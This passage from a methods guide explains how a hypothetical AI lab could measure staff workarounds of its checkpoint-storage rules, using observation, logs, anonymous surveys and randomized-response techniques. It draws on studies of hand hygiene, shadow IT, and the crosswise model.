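Like electronic monitoring, a human observer can make people follow rules more carefully, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, measured this effect in a German intensive care unit where hand-sanitiser dispensers logged every use. On ten mornings, a student openly observed staff and recorded that they disinfected their hands 70 per cent of the times they should have. By comparing dispenser use on those mornings with use in the same rooms at the same hours on other days, Rahe and colleagues estimated that the figure without an observer was about 53 per cent.

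The true difference may be larger. Their estimate is 24 per cent below the observed figure, but they also report averages of 3.9 dispenser uses per patient per hour with the observer present and 2.6 without. Those averages imply a reduction of a third, which would put the unobserved figure at about 47 per cent.

Dispenser use returned to normal as soon as the student left. A well-known hygiene specialist had recorded 80 to 85 per cent in the same unit over the years, so the observer's status may matter too, and the lab should probably not send its head of security to observe.

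*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* found a similar gap at a hospital in São Paulo. Human observers recorded compliance of 56 and 65 per cent in two phases of the study, while an electronic system recorded 40 per cent when no observer was present. The electronic figure covered all 24 hours, so differences between day and night may explain part of the gap.

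The lab can't use these figures to correct its own observations. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* lists ease of compliance among the factors that influence the Hawthorne effect, and cleaning your hands takes seconds. An engineer can't get storage approved faster when a visitor is present, but could put off copying a checkpoint until the visitor leaves. The observer would then see less copying but no increase in compliance.

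Repeat visits make this less likely, because staff often can't postpone work for a month, even if they could postpone it for an afternoon. Staff may also get used to the observer, and the same review lists habituation as one way to limit the effect. Haney and Lutters made 14 visits over a year, so they could see a full annual cycle of the agency's security events. At the lab, visits spread over several months could cover both quiet periods and the days before a deadline. But people may not relax even after repeated visits. Rahe's student came ten times in about five weeks, and average compliance during those visits was still well above normal.

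The observers in *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs* stayed for only 15 minutes at a time, because earlier work had found that hand hygiene tended to improve after about that long. They also used a cover story, which a lab that has promised to be open with its staff can't do. Van der Veen and colleagues told nurses that they were being observed, but not exactly what the observers were recording. The lab could likewise tell staff truthfully that it is studying how people move checkpoints and which controls get in the way, without showing them the observer's checklist.

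The lab can check its logs for an observer effect. A single team will have too few workarounds to compare days with and without the observer, but it may copy checkpoints often enough for that comparison. If it copies far fewer on days when the observer is there, people are probably postponing the work.

### Using the findings in logs and surveys

Suppose three interviewees from two teams mention an old project drive that people use when approved storage is full. The measurement team can search the quarter's records for checkpoints copied to that drive. If it finds 20 workaround sessions that the detector missed, the confirmed total rises from 60 to 80. Before estimating the full total, the team has to test the new search with planted events to measure its detection rate. Dividing 80 by the old rate of 60 per cent would give 133, which is too high because the improved search finds more than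 60 per cent of workarounds.

If the search finds nothing, the interviewees may have been describing an earlier period or repeating a rumour. The drive may also not send its records to the system the team searched, which the team could check by planting a copy on the drive and searching again.

Like the gatekeeper, the interviewer should tell the team only about the general practice, without names. If only one person has mentioned a drive, the interviewer could ask that person's permission, or wait until someone else mentions it, before the team searches for it.

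Researchers can also use logs to plan interview questions. If copies to unlisted drives peak in the last week of each month, the interviewer can ask what happens that week without referring to anyone's records.

Interviews give survey writers realistic situations and the words that staff use for them. Kirlappos's team turned problems from its interviews into scenarios with four possible responses each, and 1,488 employees at the first company and 641 at the second took part in the surveys. Staff at the lab might understand the term "workarounds" in different ways, so the survey could ask all 400 people whether they had saved a checkpoint to a project drive that quarter because approved storage was full.

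## Anonymous surveys that ask directly

A survey could ask all 400 people with weight access about the old project drive that came up in the interviews. But the question "Did you save a checkpoint to a project drive this quarter because approved storage was full?" would miss some of the workarounds the invented lab wants to count. An engineer who used the drive because it was faster, or who copied a checkpoint to a laptop, could truthfully answer no. The question has to cover everything that breaks the rule, in the words staff use to talk about their work.

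### Writing the question

For its copying rule, the lab might ask:

*Between 1 July and 30 September, did you copy all or part of a checkpoint to a location that was not on the approved storage list? Please leave out copies for which you had an approved exception.*

- Yes, at least once
- No
- The rule did not apply to me, because I copied no checkpoints in this period
- I don't know whether the location was on the list

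The list itself should appear under the question, so that nobody has to answer from memory.

The question covers one act and one period. If it covered copying, sharing or moving weights, a yes could mean any of the three. In *Security Incident Recognition and Reporting (SIRR)*, Grispos, Glisson and colleagues (2017) asked staff in two units of a Fortune 500 financial company whether they had personally experienced a security incident there in the past decade, and 23 per cent said yes. The researchers later wrote that "in the past year" would have been better. Few people can remember ten years accurately, and long-serving staff had more time to experience an incident.

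The word "incident" was probably a bigger problem than the decade. Earlier in the same survey, Grispos and colleagues had asked which of ten events were security incidents. Only 198 of the 598 people in the analysis classified all ten as company policy did, and almost 30 per cent counted a computer that crashed or would not start. Some of those who reported an incident may therefore have had only a computer fault. Respondents may also interpret "workaround" and "shadow IT" differently, so it is safer for a survey to describe the act.

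Asking about "compliance" is no better. Kurowski (2019), in *Response biases in policy compliance research*, compared a new scenario-based compliance scale with published ones. The published scales also counted people as compliant when their secure behaviour had nothing to do with the policy, and such people may believe they comply when they don't. For example, an engineer who encrypts every checkpoint before putting it on an unlisted drive might sincerely agree with the statement "I follow the weight-access rules".

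Neutral wording means neither accusing people nor excusing them. "Have you violated the weight-security policy?" can push people to answer no, while "Like most of your colleagues, do you sometimes use a faster drive?" can push them to answer yes. The second question also implies that most colleagues use a faster drive, which the lab doesn't know to be true.

The third answer is needed because people will answer questions that don't apply to them. Bach and Kaiser (2026), in *Demographic Patterns in Cybersecurity Culture*, surveyed a global company that serves safety-critical industries and had to delete other employees' answers to a question meant only for line managers. Without the third answer, someone at the lab who never copied a checkpoint would answer no and appear to have followed the rule. If 18 of 300 respondents say yes, they make up 6 per cent of all respondents. If 100 of the 300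 copied no checkpoints, the same 18 make up 9 per cent of the 200 who could have broken the rule. The lab can report both percentages, as it does with its other denominators.

### Asking about oneself, a colleague or an imagined case

A survey can estimate the share of people who use a workaround only by asking respondents about their own behaviour. A question about whether a colleague has used an unlisted drive feels safer to answer, but as in interviews, several people may have the same colleague in mind, and nobody may know about an engineer who works alone at night. The colleague question is still useful as a warning of possible underreporting. If 6 per cent admit to using an unlisted drive and 60 per cent say it is common on their team, either a few people do it very visibly or many are not admitting it.

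A third approach is to describe a dilemma and ask what the respondent would do. *Productive Security* (Beautement, Becker and colleagues, 2016) surveyed employees of a large multinational company using scenarios based on interviews. It found important differences between groups of staff, and the company used the work to set policy.

*Finding Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture* (Becker, Parkin and Sasse, 2017) describes such a survey, with 608 responses from a large company. Each employee received three or four scenarios, selected partly by business role. Every possible answer involved some non-compliance or a hidden drawback, and several interviewees had described and justified each one. Because there was no "right" answer, it was harder for employees to choose one that made them look good. The paper uses the choices to classify people by whether they deal with security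 problems on their own, with colleagues, through existing systems, or with the feeling that their own actions make little difference.

Such a survey can't measure how many people follow a rule, and neither could the earlier file-sharing scenario. One respondent complained that the list had no option to report a faulty connection and wait for a repair despite the work being crucial.

Survey comments can reveal actual workarounds. In the same survey, 267 people added comments, and one from the operations division wrote that teams shared logins to certain systems as "best practice" because individual logins might not be working. But 43 per cent of people who solve problems on their own commented, compared with 25 per cent of those who rely on existing systems. A tally of the comments would therefore overrepresent the people most likely to improvise.

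A scenario also has to resemble the respondent's own work. In *Measuring the Success of Context-Aware Security Behaviour Surveys*, Becker, Parkin and Sasse analysed how appropriate staff at two organisations rated the scenarios. Staff at the second found theirs more appropriate and recognisable, so the design had apparently improved. The researchers also had two people code the written comments to check whether each respondent's comments fitted the type the survey had assigned them, and concluded that some classifications were doubtful.

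The lab could add one scenario to its survey, in which an evaluation is due tomorrow and a storage request has been pending for three weeks. The answers would help the lab decide which remedy to offer, but it should not include them in its count of workarounds.

### A direct survey at a Dutch company

For *Who is the IT Department Anyway* (2024), Van Acken, Jansen and colleagues asked staff directly about unapproved tools at one of the largest professional services organisations in the Netherlands, with more than 5,000 employees. Company policy was that staff should work with the tools the organisation provided. In April and May 2023, the researchers invited about 2,000 people through mailing lists, put up flyers in the offices and offered four small prizes. Of the 638 people who started the survey, 458 finished. The researchers removed eight responses with extreme completion times, leaving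 450.

The survey asked about three types of unapproved software in three settings. These are the percentages of respondents who reported using each type:

| Type of tool | Client projects | General work tasks | Personal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications they installed themselves | 64 | 46 | 52 |
| Cloud services | 28 | 19 | 48 |
| Tools they made themselves | 20 | 12 | 10 |

A separate question found that 24 per cent used private devices or personal email for work.

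The self-installed applications included video-conferencing programs such as Zoom and WebEx. Staff used cloud services such as Google Drive, Dropbox and WeTransfer, although the company had its own cloud storage. They also made their own tools, such as spreadsheets and websites, mostly for work that the official systems didn't support.

Some of these figures don't count workarounds in the sense used here. The policy implicitly allowed external tools for private purposes, so most of the use reported in the last column probably broke no rule. Staff could also install extra software after typing a reason into a prompt, which they may reasonably have taken as permission, although the researchers classed such software as unapproved. The 64 per cent figure is good evidence that the standard tools did not meet the needs of client work, but weaker evidence of how many people knowingly bypassed a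 control.

Van Acken and colleagues also compared departments and ranks. Management used outside conferencing tools more than expected and support staff used them less, which makes sense because managers talk to clients. But the researchers ran a separate test for each type of tool, answer, setting and grouping, at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. With so many tests, chance alone would produce some significant results. Support staff also answered questions about client projects, which they rarely work on, so some may have misread the questions.

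Interviews with 32 employees then explained some of the numbers. Ten said they needed a function that the approved tools lacked, eight mentioned habit, and four said a client had required the tool. Seventeen did not know the relevant policy. Six thought their employer had already given them everything they needed, and all six were unfamiliar with the idea of shadow IT. Employees like these six could use an unapproved tool every day and honestly answer in a survey that they never had.

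The interviewees were 21 client-facing employees, seven support staff and four members of management. The researchers could not recruit anyone from the IT department, which they call a significant limitation. Staff could request approval for a tool through an online service desk, but few seemed to do so, and one interviewee described approaching IT as "a negotiation you need to win". IT staff might have said how many requests they received, how many they refused and how long they took to answer. The equivalent omission at the invented lab would be to survey the engineers who wait for storage without talking to the people who approve it.

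### Comparing commercial surveys

Headline figures from other surveys can look comparable to the Dutch ones even when they measure something else. The security company Proofpoint surveyed 8,550 users and security professionals in 15 countries for a 2024 report, and 71 per cent of the users admitted to risky actions. *When Technology Isn't Enough* (Bach, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) lists the most common ones. They include sharing passwords, but also using a work device for personal activities and replying to a message from a stranger, which many employers allow.

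Van Acken and colleagues cite a 2021 Forbes survey in which 46 per cent of executives said that shadow IT made it impossible to protect all their data, systems and applications all the time. The survey recorded executives' opinions about risk, and executives may not know what their staff do. Because the statement covers everything "all the time", an executive could agree with it even if only a single employee used shadow IT.

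Neither figure can be set beside the Dutch 64 per cent to find out where workarounds are most common.

Surveys of unapproved AI use have the same weaknesses, and their questions are harder to word. An employee may use an approved AI tool through a personal account, or an unapproved one for a private purpose that the employer permits. The questions "Do you use AI at work?" and "Do you use AI tools that your employer has not approved?" can also produce very different figures, which readers then confuse, as LayerX did with Verizon's figure for regular AI use.

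The period a survey asks about matters just as much. In LayerX's telemetry, more than twice as many employees used AI in a given quarter as in a given week, so surveys of that workforce asking about those two periods could differ just as widely even if everyone answered accurately.

The sample determines how many respondents had a rule to break. A survey that recruits office workers from many employers will include some whose employer has no AI policy. Sponsors can also have the same commercial interests as the companies that publish telemetry, and a broad question serves those interests, so it helps to check the exact wording before using the percentage.

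### Keeping answers anonymous

A survey is anonymous if nobody can connect an answer with the person who gave it, and confidential if somebody can but has promised not to reveal the connection. A form that records the user's login is therefore at best confidential, even if the lab describes it as anonymous. With a confidential survey, the lab could send reminders only to people who hadn't answered, and follow the same people from one quarter to the next. It can't do either with an anonymous survey, but respondents don't have to trust that new managers will keep the promise. Anonymity is probably the better choice here, because the lab is asking people to admit that they broke a rule.

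The Dutch researchers set their survey not to store network addresses. They recruited interviewees through the survey but could not match anyone's answers to an interview. Respondents could leave an email address to enter a prize draw. A lab that offers a prize should collect email addresses in a separate form, because an address stored with the answers would undo the anonymity.

A survey that doesn't ask for names can still identify people if it asks about their jobs. Suppose the lab has 400 people, with 40 teams, four levels of seniority and five job titles. There are 800 possible combinations, so many respondents will be the only person with theirs. If the one senior research engineer on the evaluation team answers yes, a manager who sees the response can tell who gave it.

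People who answer a small anonymous survey can easily be identified. Bach and colleagues ran a pilot at DNV, a Norwegian risk-management company, and received 34 anonymous responses from one of two countries. Their published breakdown lists one temporary employee and one person who had worked there for less than a year. Readers can't see how either of them answered, but a colleague with access to the individual responses could probably have worked out who they were.

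Surveys usually protect anonymity with a minimum group size, and nobody publishes or sees separate results for smaller groups. The smallest group in Bach and Kaiser's company-wide survey had 11 people. They also left out country and division, partly to protect anonymity.

A minimum group size of ten can still expose individual answers. Two large groups can overlap in a single person, so the minimum has to apply to every combination of groups the lab reports. Readers can also work out a person's answer by subtraction. If 3 people in a team of 12 said yes, and a separate figure shows 2 yeses among the 11 who aren't managers, the manager said yes. And if everyone in a group gives the same answer, the result reveals each person's answer, however large the group is.

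The simplest solution is for the lab to ask only which of four broad areas a person works in. Even then, 18 yeses would average four or five per area, too few to rank the areas reliably. Someone outside the lab should also remove project names and other revealing details from the written comments before the lab sees them.

Hosting a survey outside the company keeps individual answers away from the employer. Van Acken and colleagues used Utrecht University's survey system, which only the research team could open, and agreed with the company to publish only aggregated results. One of the researchers was an intern at the company, so the separation wasn't complete, and a lab should tell its staff about any such tie. Grispos and colleagues ran their survey on the financial company's own intranet, so staff had to trust the company not to look up who had said what.

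An outside survey usually reaches staff as a link in an email, which they are trained not to trust. In the DNV pilot, 67 per cent of the 258 people invited in one country responded, but only 30 per cent of the 113 in the other. The second country had a policy of "no links in emails". Some staff in both countries had reported the invitation as phishing, and people in the first country also noticed the inconsistent fonts and the missing company logo.

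For the company-wide survey, Bach and Kaiser let internal staff open the questionnaire from the intranet instead. External workers had no intranet access, so they still received a link, with instructions to contact the project manager if they wanted to check that it was real. The lab could put the link to an outside survey on its intranet. Team leads could announce the survey in meetings, and the security team could confirm that it was genuine without being able to see the answers.

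### People who do not answer

Of the invented lab's 400 people, 300 answer and 18 say yes, which is 6 per cent of respondents. The other 100 might differ from them, and the resulting error is called non-response bias. The lab can work out how large it could be without knowing anything about those 100 people. If every answer is honest, the extremes are:

lowest share = 18 ÷ 400 = 4.5 per cent (none of the 100 used a workaround)

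highest share = (18 + 100) ÷ 400 = 29.5 per cent (all of them did)

The gap between the lowest and highest possible rates always equals the proportion who didn't answer, here 25 percentage points. If 380 people answered and 23 of them said yes, still about 6 per cent, the range would narrow to 5.75 to 10.75 per cent. Persuading another 80 people to respond would improve the estimate more than adding questions would.

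By the same arithmetic, a large survey may establish little when most people don't answer it. In the Dutch study, 64 per cent of the 450 respondents, or 288 people, reported installing their own software for client projects. If all 450 came from the 2,000 people on the mailing lists, the share of those 2,000 who had done so could be anywhere from 14 to 92 per cent.

The extremes are unlikely, and the lab can narrow the range by stating an assumption. If people who didn't answer were between half and three times as likely to have used a workaround as people who answered, between 3 and 18 of the 100 used one. The share for all 400 would then lie between 5.25 and 9 per cent. But the lab can't confirm the assumption from the survey, so it should publish both ranges.

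As with the interview volunteers, the error could go either way. Some of the people missing from the DNV pilot refused to open the link because they were following a security rule. Losing careful people like these could make the rate look too high. Bach and colleagues also mention that security enthusiasts may have been more likely to take part, which could make it look too low.

Researchers sometimes compare early and late respondents, on the theory that people who answer late resemble those who never do. Bach and Kaiser received answers from 6,502 of 21,148 people, or about 31 per cent, and compared those who replied in early July, in the following month and in late August. They found only very small differences, on two of nine topics, and concluded that the sample remained broadly representative.

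That conclusion is too strong, because everyone in the comparison had answered, and the other 69 per cent may have had reasons for not responding that have nothing to do with being slow. A late reply in July or August may also just mean that someone had been on holiday. Comparing respondents with the whole staff also helps, but only for characteristics the employer knows. For example, support staff made up 7.8 per cent of the Dutch sample and about 16.6 per cent of the organisation. Such a comparison can show that a department is missing, but it can't show whether people who use unapproved tools are missing.

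### People who do not answer truthfully

Social desirability bias is respondents' tendency to give answers that make them look good. It may have affected Bach and Kaiser's survey, where the median score for password management was 5 out of 5. Perhaps most of the staff handled passwords very well, but they would have produced the same score by choosing the answers they knew looked good.

The lab can correct for underreporting if it knows what share of the people who used a workaround admit it. If that share is 60 per cent, the 18 yeses mean that 18 ÷ 0.6 = 30 of the 300 respondents used one, or 10 per cent. If the 100 people who didn't answer used workarounds at the same rate, that adds another 10 people and brings the total to 40, the true figure for the invented lab.

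The lab doesn't know that the admission rate is 60 per cent. At 90 per cent, the same 18 yeses would mean 20 people, or 6.7 per cent of respondents. At 30 per cent, they would mean 60 people, or 20 per cent. Non-response adds to this uncertainty. With 60 per cent admission and nothing known about the 100 people who didn't respond, the share of all 400 could be anywhere from 7.5 to 32.5 per cent. Only the lower limit of 4.5 per cent, which is the 18 yeses divided by all 400 people, needs no assumption about honesty, as long as nobody says yes by mistake.

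Researchers have tried to detect the bias with additional questions. Abels, Smith and Ortloff (2025), in *I never reuse passwords!*, developed a 13-item scale for security and privacy studies. It uses statements about behaviour that most people admire but few manage, such as "I never reuse passwords" and "I always read the terms and conditions completely before I agree to them", so someone who claims to do everything right is probably exaggerating. For two items, on pirated software and illegal films, the desirable answer is a denial.

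Not everyone sees the same behaviour as desirable, so the researchers asked 867 other people to judge each item. The share who found it desirable became its weight, from 0.68 for reading privacy policies to 0.84 for being as polite online as offline. A respondent's score is:

score = sum of the weights of the items answered desirably ÷ 9.83

The divisor is the sum of all 13 weights, so the score runs from 0 to 1. A person who gives the desirable answer only on reusing passwords (weight 0.69) and on politeness (0.84) scores 1.53 ÷ 9.83, or about 0.16. Researchers can compare their sample's scores with those of the 824 Americans in the validation study. Higher scores suggest that answers elsewhere in the questionnaire may be too flattering, but no formula converts the scores into an admission rate.

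The lab can't simply give this scale to its AI researchers, because Abels and colleagues excluded everyone who had worked in computer science, studied it or had it as a hobby. Their definition of computer science included artificial intelligence. In the validation study, this exclusion removed 509 of 1,398 recruits.

They had good reason to do so. In an early test, people with a computing background gave reading the terms and conditions a median desirability of 6 out of 7, compared with 4 among everyone else. Some statements that are implausible for most people may also be true for experts. An engineer with a password manager can easily have a different password for every account, and would get a high score by answering truthfully. An experienced user may also ignore a security warning because they know it is a false alarm, and not be embarrassed to say so.

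Nobody has yet checked the scale against observed behaviour, even among the general public. Abels and colleagues found that it correlated moderately (0.43) with the best-known general scale of social desirability, which suggests that the two measure related things. But they cite a meta-analysis of general scales that found no consistent link with behaviour in economic games, and they recommend testing their own scale against behaviour.

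Kurowski found no significant relationship between a general social desirability scale and answers about policy compliance, but the study had only 54 participants. In a sample of that size, a correlation has to exceed about 0.27 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a weaker bias.

The admission rate can also change over time, which makes trends hard to interpret. Suppose the lab keeps its promises after the first survey, and staff come to trust it more. In the next quarter, 30 of 300 respondents have again used a workaround, but now 80 per cent of them admit it. The number of yeses rises from 18 to 24, and the reported share from 6 to 8 per cent, although nobody has changed how they handle checkpoints. A director might conclude that the rule was failing, when more people were simply telling the truth. Comparing answers with logs can help to estimate the admission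 rate. Randomized response is meant to raise it by letting chance partly decide each answer, so that a yes no longer proves that the respondent used a workaround.

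## Survey methods that hide each person's answer

An engineer at the invented lab who copied a checkpoint to an unlisted drive may not believe that the survey is anonymous. The lab could therefore ask everyone to roll two dice in private before answering whether they have broken the copying rule. Anyone who rolls a total of 2, 3 or 4 answers yes, anyone who rolls 11 or 12 answers no, and everyone else tells the truth. A manager who later sees the engineer's yes can't be sure whether the engineer broke the rule or rolled a low total. The lab can still estimate how many people broke the rule, because it knows how likely each total is.

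This method, forced response, is a form of randomized response. The list experiment and the crosswise model hide answers without dice. All three methods make the estimate less precise, so they are worth using only if they get people to answer considerably more honestly.

### Lists and matching answers

In a list experiment, the lab randomly divides respondents into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I attended a conference this quarter". The other sees the same four plus "I copied all or part of a checkpoint to a location that was not on the approved storage list". Respondents report only how many statements apply to them, so an engineer who answers 3 hasn't revealed which three. An answer of 5 does reveal the copying, because it means every statement applies, so the lab should choose harmless statements that rarely all apply to the same person.

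The crosswise model pairs the sensitive statement with a harmless one whose frequency is known, such as "My mother was born in November or December". The respondent reports only whether the statements are both true or both false, or whether just one is true. Neither answer is an obvious denial, whereas in forced response a nervous person can always say no. The lab shouldn't use respondents' own birthdays, because its human resources department knows them and could work out the hidden answers.

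### Estimating the share of people

Two dice can land in 36 equally likely ways. Six of these give a total of 2, 3 or 4, three give 11 or 12, and the other 27 give a total from 5 to 10. One person in six therefore has to say yes, one in 12 has to say no, and three in four answer truthfully:

P(yes) = 1/6 + (3/4) × true share

true share = (P(yes) − 1/6) ÷ (3/4)

Suppose 72 of 300 people at the lab say yes, or 24 per cent. The formula gives (0.24 − 0.167) ÷ 0.75, which is about 9.8 per cent. About 50 of the 300 will have rolled a number that required them to say yes, and about 225 a number that required the truth. Subtracting 50 from 72 leaves 22 yeses among those 225, which is again about 9.8 per cent.

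A yes still reveals something about the person who gave it. If 10 per cent of people have actually used a workaround, someone who says yes has a 38 per cent chance of being one of them, and someone who says no has a chance of about 1 per cent. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026), which applies the method to marking AI-written text, calls this protection "plausible deniability" and explains how to limit what one answer reveals. Repeated answers reveal more. If the lab could link two quarterly surveys, and each person used workarounds in both quarters or in neither, someone who said yes twice would have a 77 per cent chance of having used one. So the lab should keep the survey anonymous even when it uses dice.

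The dice also add error. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance, is:

standard error = √(P(yes) × (1 − P(yes)) ÷ number of respondents) ÷ (3/4)

For 72 yeses out of 300, the standard error is 3.3 percentage points, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 3 to 16 per cent. At a true share of exactly 10 per cent, the standard error is also 3.3 points, compared with 1.7 if everyone answered a direct question honestly. The lab would need almost 1,100 respondents to match the precision of 300 honest direct answers, but only 400 people have access to the weights.

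De Schrijver (2012) writes in *Sample Survey on Sensitive Topics* that forced response needs a sample twice as large as direct questions do. That is about right when 30 per cent of people have done what the survey asks about, but rarer behaviour needs an even larger sample.

These standard errors treat the 300 respondents as a random sample from a much larger group. If all 400 people answered a direct question honestly, there would be no sampling error, because the lab would have asked everyone. With forced response, the dice alone would still produce a standard error of about 2.4 points.

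Comparisons over time are even less reliable. If the true share fell from 10 to 5 per cent between two forced-response surveys of 300 people, the difference would be statistically significant only about one time in five. Results for individual teams would be too imprecise to be useful.

The crosswise model has a similar error. Let *p* be the share of people whose mothers were born in November or December. Those who used a workaround give matching answers only if their mother was born in those months, and everyone else gives matching answers only if she wasn't:

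P(same) = *p* × true share + (1 − *p*) × (1 − true share)

true share = (P(same) + *p* − 1) ÷ (2*p* − 1)

If *p* is 0.158, a figure from German birth statistics, 232 matching answers out of 300 give an estimate of 10 per cent, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. The harmless statement must not apply to exactly half of people, because the formula would then require dividing by zero.

A list experiment estimates the share of people to whom the extra statement applies by taking the average count in the group that saw it and subtracting the average in the other group. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.0, the estimated share is 10 per cent. But people's counts differ mostly because of the harmless statements. If each harmless statement applied to half the staff, independently of the others, two groups of 150 would give a standard error of about 12 percentage points and a 95 per cent interval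 from −13 to 33 per cent. The lab could reduce the error by choosing harmless statements that nearly everyone or nearly no one would agree with, but then a colleague could guess a person's count for those statements and notice if the reported count was one higher.

### A test on people caught for benefit fraud

Researchers can test whether people answer more honestly when their answers are hidden by questioning people whose behaviour they already know. Van der Heijden, van Gils and colleagues did this in *A comparison of randomized response, CASAQ, and direct questioning* with people in three Dutch cities whom the authorities had caught committing social security fraud. In 1995, interviewers asked them whether they had ever left out part of the income they were legally required to declare. The interviewers did not know that these people had been caught, and the respondents did not know that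 the researchers would find this out.

The researchers used four methods. Some respondents used forced response with the same dice rule as above. Others drew a playing card from each of two stacks, one with 80 per cent red cards and one with 20 per cent. They named the colour of the card from the first stack if their true answer was yes, and from the second if it was no. The rest answered directly, either to an interviewer or on a computer whose screen the interviewer couldn't see.

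| Method | Respondents | Estimated share who admitted fraud (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | 105 | 49 |
| Forced response | 96 | 43 |
| Direct question from an interviewer | 99 | 25 |
| Direct question on a computer | 47 | 19 |

Both forms of randomized response did significantly better than the interviewer's direct question. The true figure was 100 per cent, so about half or more of the respondents still didn't admit fraud. Some may not have seen themselves as guilty, since the authorities also counted people who had reported a new job late. Van der Heijden and colleagues suggest that randomized response largely overcame respondents' wish to look good but was less successful against their fear of repercussions. Engineers who worry about their jobs may have the same fear.

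The comparison between the methods has two limitations. Interviewers moved people who had great difficulty with a method to the direct question (22 per cent of those who started on the computer, 9 per cent of those using dice and 5 per cent of those using cards), so the final groups were no longer fully random. Also, every respondent in the analysis had committed fraud, so the test couldn't show whether a method also makes innocent people look guilty.

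### A test that included honest people

Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, measured both kinds of error. They recruited 6,505 people in the US through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and analysed the answers of 6,152. Each person played one of two dice games for a $2 bonus.

In the prediction game, players privately predicted a roll, rolled an on-screen die and reported whether they had been right. Nobody could tell which players had cheated, but only one in six should have won by luck, so Höglinger and Jann worked out from the extra winners that about 25 per cent had cheated. In the other game, players won by rolling a six, and the computer recorded the roll. Only about 5 per cent cheated in that game, probably because players could see that someone might check.

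The researchers then asked the players whether they had reported their result honestly. They randomly assigned players to a direct question, forced response, the crosswise model or the unrelated-question method, in which chance decides whether a person answers the sensitive question or a harmless one. For forced response, players privately chose one of twelve fields on the screen and followed the instruction hidden in it.

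In the table, a false negative is a cheater who did not admit cheating, and a false positive is an honest player whom the method counted as a cheater. The rates are estimates for groups because the indirect methods hide individual answers.

| Method | False negatives, prediction game (%) | False positives, both games |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 90 | close to zero |
| Forced response | about 90 | below zero |
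| Unrelated question | 85 | close to zero |
| Crosswise model | about 72 | 10.7% (prediction), 11.9% (roll a six) |

The crosswise model was the only method that clearly got more cheats to admit cheating, but it also wrongly counted more than one in ten honest players as cheats. In the roll-a-six game, the direct question had the lowest false-negative rate, about 30 per cent. The other methods' rates ranged up to 59 per cent, although most of these differences could have been due to chance. Höglinger and Jann suggest that some people who would have felt obliged to answer a direct question truthfully used the indirect methods to hide a lie.

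The false-positive rate below zero means that some honest players said no when they were supposed to say yes. De Schrijver gives the example of an innocent marketer whose dice require a yes to a question about price fixing. Saying yes feels like a false confession, so the marketer says no. If 10 of the 50 people at the lab whose dice required a yes did the same, the number of yeses would fall from 72 to 62 and the estimate from 9.8 to 5.3 per cent.

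Respondents' lack of trust in these methods may be a bigger problem than their lack of understanding. De Schrijver compared online versions of forced response and the unrelated-question method. People understood forced response significantly better, but had little trust in either method.

Cheating for $2 in an anonymous online task is very different from breaking a rule at work, so the lab shouldn't expect the same error rates. Höglinger and Jann also couldn't establish why honest people gave wrong answers under the crosswise model, although they suspect confusion.

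### Why a higher estimate can be worse

Researchers usually don't know the true share of people who engage in a behaviour, so they compare an indirect method with a direct question. If the behaviour is embarrassing and the indirect method gives a higher figure, they conclude that people answered more honestly under that method. This is often called the "more is better" assumption.

By that standard, the crosswise model did best in the prediction game. About 25 per cent of players cheated, and the model's estimate was just over 15 per cent, while the other methods all gave less than 5 per cent. But cheats who admitted it contributed only about 7 percentage points to that estimate (28 per cent of the 25 per cent who cheated). Honest players wrongly counted as cheats contributed about 8 points (10.7 per cent of the other 75 per cent), so more than half of the apparent cheats had not cheated.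 In the roll-a-six game, where few people cheated, the same error produced an estimate about 8 points too high.

At the lab, 30 of the 300 respondents had used a workaround. A false-positive rate of 11 per cent among the other 270 would add about 30 people to the estimate. The estimate would then be 20 per cent instead of 10, even if everyone who had used a workaround answered honestly.

A higher estimate can be the more accurate one. Van der Heijden and colleagues tried the card method in a survey of the general Dutch population, and 30 per cent reported having a personal loan, compared with 16 per cent when asked directly. The national credit register also put the figure at 30 per cent. But they had no records for individuals, so they couldn't rule out that false yeses and false noes had cancelled out.

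Some false positives may come from respondents who tick an answer at random. Walzenbach and Hinz, in *Pouring water into wine* (2019), argue that this could also explain the high estimates that earlier studies credited to honesty. Random answers split evenly between "same" and "different", which pulls a crosswise estimate towards 50 per cent. If one person in ten at the lab answered at random and everyone else was honest, the estimate would be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 14 per cent. If nobody had broken the rule, it would still be 5 per cent.

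### The defence of the crosswise model

Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022), in *More than random responding*, tested the two explanations against each other with 6,504 German adults. They used the extended crosswise model, which gives two groups harmless statements with opposite probabilities. For example, one group's statement might be about having a birthday in November or December, and the other's about having one from January to October. Both groups should produce the same estimate, so a large difference suggests that people favour one of the answers.

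The test used eight statements about good and bad behaviour, some common and some rare. If people lie less under the crosswise model, estimates of bad behaviour should rise and estimates of good behaviour should fall, however common the behaviour is. If people tick answers at random, all the estimates should move towards 50 per cent.

Six of the eight estimates differed significantly from those for direct questions, all in the direction expected if people were answering more honestly. The best evidence came from a good but uncommon behaviour. The crosswise model gave an estimate of 30 per cent for people who had intervened to stop violence against women or children, compared with 40 per cent when people were asked directly. Random ticking can't explain the lower estimate, because it would have moved the figure up towards 50 per cent.

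The two explanations also make opposite predictions for the statements about common bad behaviour, but the results for these were unclear. The crosswise estimate for "I sometimes lie" was lower than the estimate from direct questions, and the one for keeping excess change was higher, but neither difference was significant. The two crosswise groups also differed significantly on three of the eight statements. Meisters and colleagues conclude that random answers can't account for most of the model's apparent success, though they accept that some answers may be random. Their evidence supports this, but they couldn't measure false positives because they didn't know the truth about each respondent.

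The broadest support comes from *Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2021), which reviewed 45 studies. Its meta-analysis found that the crosswise model gave higher estimates of undesirable behaviour than direct questions did, by an average of 0.49 on the probit scale. If 6 per cent of people admit to a behaviour when asked directly, that difference would mean a crosswise estimate of about 14 per cent.

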